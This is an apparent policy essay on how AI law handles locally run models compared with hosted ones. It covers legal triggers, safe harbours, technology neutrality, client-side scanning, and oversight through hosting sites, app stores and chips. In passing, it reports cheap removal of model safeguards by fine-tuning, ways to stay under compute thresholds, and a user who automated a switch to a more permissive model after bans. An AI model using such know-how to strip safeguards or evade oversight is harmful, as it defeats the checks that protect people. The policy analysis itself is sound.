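| Capability | The developer tests the model and fixes what it finds before launch. A regulator repeats the tests through the API. | The developer tests the full model and the phone maker tests its compressed copy. A regulator buys a phone and tests it. | The developer tests the weights before publishing them. A regulator can repeat the tests, but needs early access to stop publication. |
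| Uses and harms only | The user must not attack the clinic. Police trace the attack and ask the developer for logs. | The user has the same duty. Police need the phone, plus any logs on the servers. | The user has the same duty. Police have to identify the attacker from traces at the clinic and seize the workstation. |
| Architecture | The developer looks for misuse. An inspector checks its logs and sends test requests. | The phone maker looks for misuse on its servers. Nobody has a duty for requests the phone answers alone. | Nobody has a duty. |
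| Capability, with duties that depend on control | The developer tests, filters, monitors and bans. An inspector checks the logs and sends test requests. | The phone maker filters requests on the phone and the servers, and updates both. An inspector tests a phone and examines the server software. | The developer tests before publication and warns people about flaws it learns of later. A regulator checks the test results and the warnings. |

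The choice of trigger makes fairly little practical difference for the API, because one company can carry out almost any duty. It matters more for the phone. Under the architecture trigger, if a user switched to airplane mode, no company would have to do anything about the request, although the compressed copy on the phone would probably help less with the attack.

When a user plans an attack with a model on their own workstation, no choice of legal trigger lets anyone notice during the planning. The developer can act before publishing the model, and the police can act after the break-in. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't choose an architecture trigger in the hope of controlling local use, since it mainly helps them decide what to require of hosts.

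Punishing harm afterwards is reasonable when a landlord uses a local model to reject tenants unfairly, because the tenants can complain and a court can order compensation. It is less adequate for the clinic, whose patients may miss treatment before the police find anyone, and it would be a poor response to an epidemic.

Capability testing happens early enough, but people may use a modified version of the model that was tested. Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Another group used 100 training examples and one hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2, an open model from Meta, comply with nearly every unsafe request it had originally refused. A regulator would therefore have to test the workstation's model as if its refusals had been removed.

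Combining a capability trigger with duties that depend on control works best in this example. It covers answers the phone generates itself and doesn't require the developer to monitor a workstation it can't reach. But companies will argue about what they control. The phone maker might say it can't change the model, and the developer might say it can't change the phone, so the law would need to make one of them responsible for the finished product, as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

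### Does existing law assume the cloud?

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argued in 2025 that AI policy rests on an unspoken assumption that models run in data centres, where authorities can find them. Most rules therefore rely on hosts to monitor use and fix faults, and these rules stop working once people run models on their own machines. China's internet controls, for example, can block a foreign chatbot, but once someone brings in a copy of a model on a memory stick, the controls can no longer block it. China and the EU require labels on some AI-generated content, but someone running a model locally can leave the label out or use another model to remove it.

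He illustrates the problem with an informal test. When he asked for false information about elections, hosted models refused, except that the French company Mistral's chatbot wrote some about American elections but refused for French ones. Local models generally complied. When he asked for violent content, most local models refused as well. The exception, a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that somebody had retrained not to refuse, gave instructions for attacking buildings.

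This is weak evidence about the effect of location. Some of the hosted models were far larger than anything that fits on his laptop, so they may have refused more often because they had better training. In the test of violent content, the difference came from retraining, and people can also retrain an open model on a rented server. Sokhansanj does not present the test as rigorous, and he acknowledges that evidence about the misuse of local models is limited because such misuse is hard to trace.

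His broader argument is right about enforcement but less accurate about what the law covers. The EU's AI Act already covers an employer that ranks applicants on its own laptops. That employer can also be found, since it has an address, staff who may report it, and applicants who may sue. The argument applies best to private individuals and criminal groups, whom regulators can't easily identify in advance.

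Sokhansanj considers monitoring private computers both impractical and a violation of people's rights, so most of his remedies are voluntary. Open-source communities would agree on ways to label AI-generated content and enforce them through reputation and peer review. Programs he calls ethical runtime environments would run local models within limits the user sets. For example, a therapist could block content that might harm vulnerable patients, and a researcher working with dangerous material could keep an audit log. Automated tools would scan public software projects for signs that someone is building something harmful. Governments, professions, model-hosting sites and community groups would share authority, an arrangement known as polycentric governance.

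These measures would help people who want to use local models responsibly. A parent could set limits for a child, and a hospital could detect a tampered model. But the measures would hardly affect the person attacking the clinic, who can turn the limits off and has no reason to publish the project. Peer pressure also has little effect on people who work alone.

The most promising remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from lawsuits if they take specified precautions. Ohio already offers one to organisations that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. Under Sokhansanj's proposal, a developer could qualify by testing for foreseeable risks, guarding against attempts to get round safeguards, and documenting what the model can do, while a business that uses the model could qualify by following the developer's safety guidelines. This gives a company a reason to take precautions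 even when no one is inspecting it, because it will need to prove it took them if someone sues.

A safe harbour, however, gives little incentive to someone who doesn't expect a lawsuit. It would influence a clinic that uses a local model to summarise medical records much more than a teenager with a gaming computer. Critics of the data-breach laws also say these laws give powerful companies immunity without improving security. A bill introduced in California in 2025 would have protected developers that accept oversight from an organisation chosen by the state's attorney general, and Sokhansanj asks who would sit on that organisation's board. If the largest AI companies chose the board, the protection could become easy to obtain.

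### Technology neutrality

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should regulate conduct or results and let people choose the technical means. A neutral law needs fewer amendments when technology changes, and it doesn't push customers towards one kind of product. Rules that apply to "cloud AI" seem to violate this principle.

Copyright law shows how rules built around one architecture can become outdated. In *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, Moody (2026) argues that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive assumed people would share material mainly through a few large companies such as Google and Facebook. People can now create material with models on their own computers, where no platform can check it. Moody compares the directive to an 1865 British law that required someone to walk at least 55 metres ahead of a self-propelled vehicle with a red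 flag. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since people still post much of what they create on large platforms, but the directive does little about what they create at home.

A neutrally worded law can still affect architectures very differently. If a rule required every developer to stop any misuse it learned about, Anthropic could comply by banning an account, but Moonshot could not stop someone who had downloaded Kimi K3. A court would have to either excuse Moonshot because of how it supplied the model or punish it, which would in effect prohibit publishing capable models. Either way, a judge would have to decide how architecture affects liability because lawmakers had avoided the question.

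Technological neutrality is a good reason to keep the words "cloud" and "local" out of a law, but it does little to justify ignoring who controls a system. The EU's duty to keep logs takes account of who controls the logs without naming a technology, so it would probably still make sense if companies invented a new way to supply models.

### Unstable boundaries

Because assistants like Siri switch between the phone and a server, a legal duty that depends on where the model runs might apply to only part of a conversation. Lawyers would also have to decide whether a model counts as local if it runs on a rented server that only the customer renting it can access.

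The other triggers have unstable boundaries too. People can buy a general assistant and use it for hiring, which changes its legal purpose without changing the software. Training thresholds are also easy to avoid. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing one. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computation when the model answers, for example by having it try a problem many times or reason for longer. Ansari gives an example in which an ability that would normally require 10^26 training operations requires only 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

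A user with a workstation can do the same thing by letting a model run all night on one problem. So a regulator can't assume that a model below the threshold is harmless just because it runs on modest hardware.

Architecture is probably the easiest of the three to change, since a company can move a function to another machine without retraining the model or finding new customers. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by looking at the whole product over time. If a phone maker can read some of the requests to an assistant and update the whole assistant, the law could give the company the same duties whichever machine answers a question.

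### Moving to lighter rules

If the law attaches more duties to hosted models than to local ones, some users and companies will move to local models. The evidence from 2026 suggests that restrictions increase interest in alternatives, but it doesn't show a large move to local machines.

Hürriyet Daily News' July report *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, who called the June suspension of Anthropic's models "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But the order to Anthropic came on 12 June, so most of the fall probably had other causes, and the report mentions rising prices. OpenRouter's customers also use models over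 the internet, so the figures show that they changed models but not that they brought their AI in-house.

In a clearer example of avoidance, the developer of the chikungunya platform automated the switch to a more permissive model after Anthropic's bans. This is only one case, but it involved the kind of user monitoring is meant to stop.

The effect of moving from hosted to local AI depends on who moves. If a law firm brings its AI in-house to avoid a host's logging, its clients may gain privacy and nobody else loses much. If someone who wants to alter a virus makes the same move, the hosting company loses its chance to notice. That person has to accept a weaker model, but the gap shrinks as open models improve, so strict duties for hosts are likely to provide less protection over time.

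Lawmakers can give businesses less reason to move AI models from the cloud to their own machines by attaching some duties to how a model is used. A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan would still have to do so if it ran the model on its own servers. Requiring tests before publication would likewise discourage developers from releasing weights just to escape a host's duties.

A related objection is that duties for hosts favour the largest cloud companies. A monitoring team that costs €1 million a year would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns €5 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns €2 million. Small companies have already objected to restrictions on the models they build on. *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies urged the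 White House not to limit access to Chinese open models, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter.

Exempting every small host would solve this problem, but people banned by the large companies could then turn to the exempt hosts. A better rule would scale a company's duties to the abilities of the models it hosts. A five-person firm hosting a model that translates menus would need to do almost nothing, but if it hosted a model that could help attack a clinic, it would need proper monitoring, perhaps from a specialist that serves many small hosts.

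### Making private devices report

Lawmakers could try to close the gap by requiring devices to report dangerous use. An operating system might check what people ask a local model and alert the authorities to anything suspicious. The long dispute over scanning for images of child sexual abuse gives a good idea of how such a proposal would fare.

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with digital fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. This is **client-side scanning**, which checks files on the user's device instead of on a server. Apple's staff would examine an account only after about 30 matches. Critics warned that a government could make Apple check for other pictures, such as a protest poster. Apple soon postponed the plan and had abandoned it by December 2022, according to a post listed in *EU Council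 Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Tsai quotes a report that in November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped an explicit obligation to scan all private messages. The dispute has since focused on voluntary scanning, which companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft already do.

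The temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026 (Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*). Europol, the EU's police agency, was concerned that investigators would lose important evidence (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). In July the EU adopted another temporary law, which lasts until 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)).

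Negotiators have not agreed on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that leaked documents suggested in June that they had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. But a text leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which currently chairs the Council, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's warning that this could allow client-side scanning. The European Parliament wants compulsory searches aimed at suspects instead of voluntary scanning of everyone. The talks are due to end on 8 December, but Reuter thinks it is far from certain that they will.

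Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The main arguments predate the letter. In 2021 researchers argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, argued in 2025 that technology for matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*).

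The foundation's argument is fairly strong for known images, but it would not apply to AI. Investigators can confirm that a picture shows abuse and add it to a list. They can't make a similar list of dangerous requests, because a question about a flaw in the clinic's software might come from an attacker or from the clinic's technician. Anthropic has trouble making this distinction with its filters, even though its staff can read whole conversations.

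Even a low error rate would also produce many false reports. If 10 million people each sent ten requests a day to local models, and the scanner wrongly flagged one request in 100,000, the police would receive 1,000 false reports a day, each exposing someone's private request.

Scanning would also miss the people it was meant to find. Someone sending an encrypted message must use an app that the recipient also uses, but a person running a model alone can choose any program, including one that doesn't report, and disconnect the computer from the internet. Compulsory reporting would therefore mostly affect people who had nothing to hide or didn't know how to avoid it. It would also take away the privacy that makes local models valuable to dissidents.

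A duty limited to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses would be easier to defend. Governments already inspect these laboratories and could require them to log how their staff use local models. Inspectors would know where to look and would not have to search private homes.

### What can still reach local use

Governments can influence local use without looking inside private machines, through the companies that distribute models and hardware and through the courts.

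Model-hosting sites are the easiest place to start, because most people get their models there. Sokhansanj describes a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. Hugging Face quickly removed it, but copies remained available elsewhere. Hosting sites can also protect well-meaning users from attackers, who sometimes replace a legitimate model with a malicious one.

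App stores have much more control over phones than over desktop computers, because many people install phone software only from Apple or Google. A store could remove an app that uses a local model to undress people in photographs, and most users would not look for another copy. Desktop computers can run programs from any website and are powerful enough for more dangerous models.

Chip sales matter most for the largest open models. Ansari cites an argument by Gomes that restricting access to open models without also governing hardware moves the risk elsewhere. Export controls can act on hardware at what Khawam calls the right chokepoints, but even these controls depend on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of its controls on chips and computing power.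 Neither approach would affect someone who already owns a gaming computer. A shop that sells graphics cards can't tell which customer plans to attack a clinic, and requiring a licence for every card would burden millions of gamers.

Liability can apply to any architecture, but only after harm has occurred and only against someone the victim can identify. Sokhansanj reports that courts had not settled how to divide responsibility between developers, businesses and users, though the prevailing view was that whoever deploys an AI system should expect to be liable. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. Clearer rules would probably improve the behaviour of landlords, employers and hospitals, which have money and reputations to lose. They would also give insurers a reason to ask how a client uses its local models.

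A skilled attacker with a workstation can avoid all of these measures. The attacker already has the weights and the hardware, doesn't need an app store, and hopes to avoid being sued by the clinic. The clinic therefore has to rely on its own defences, such as installing security updates quickly and keeping copies of patient records where an intruder can't reach them.
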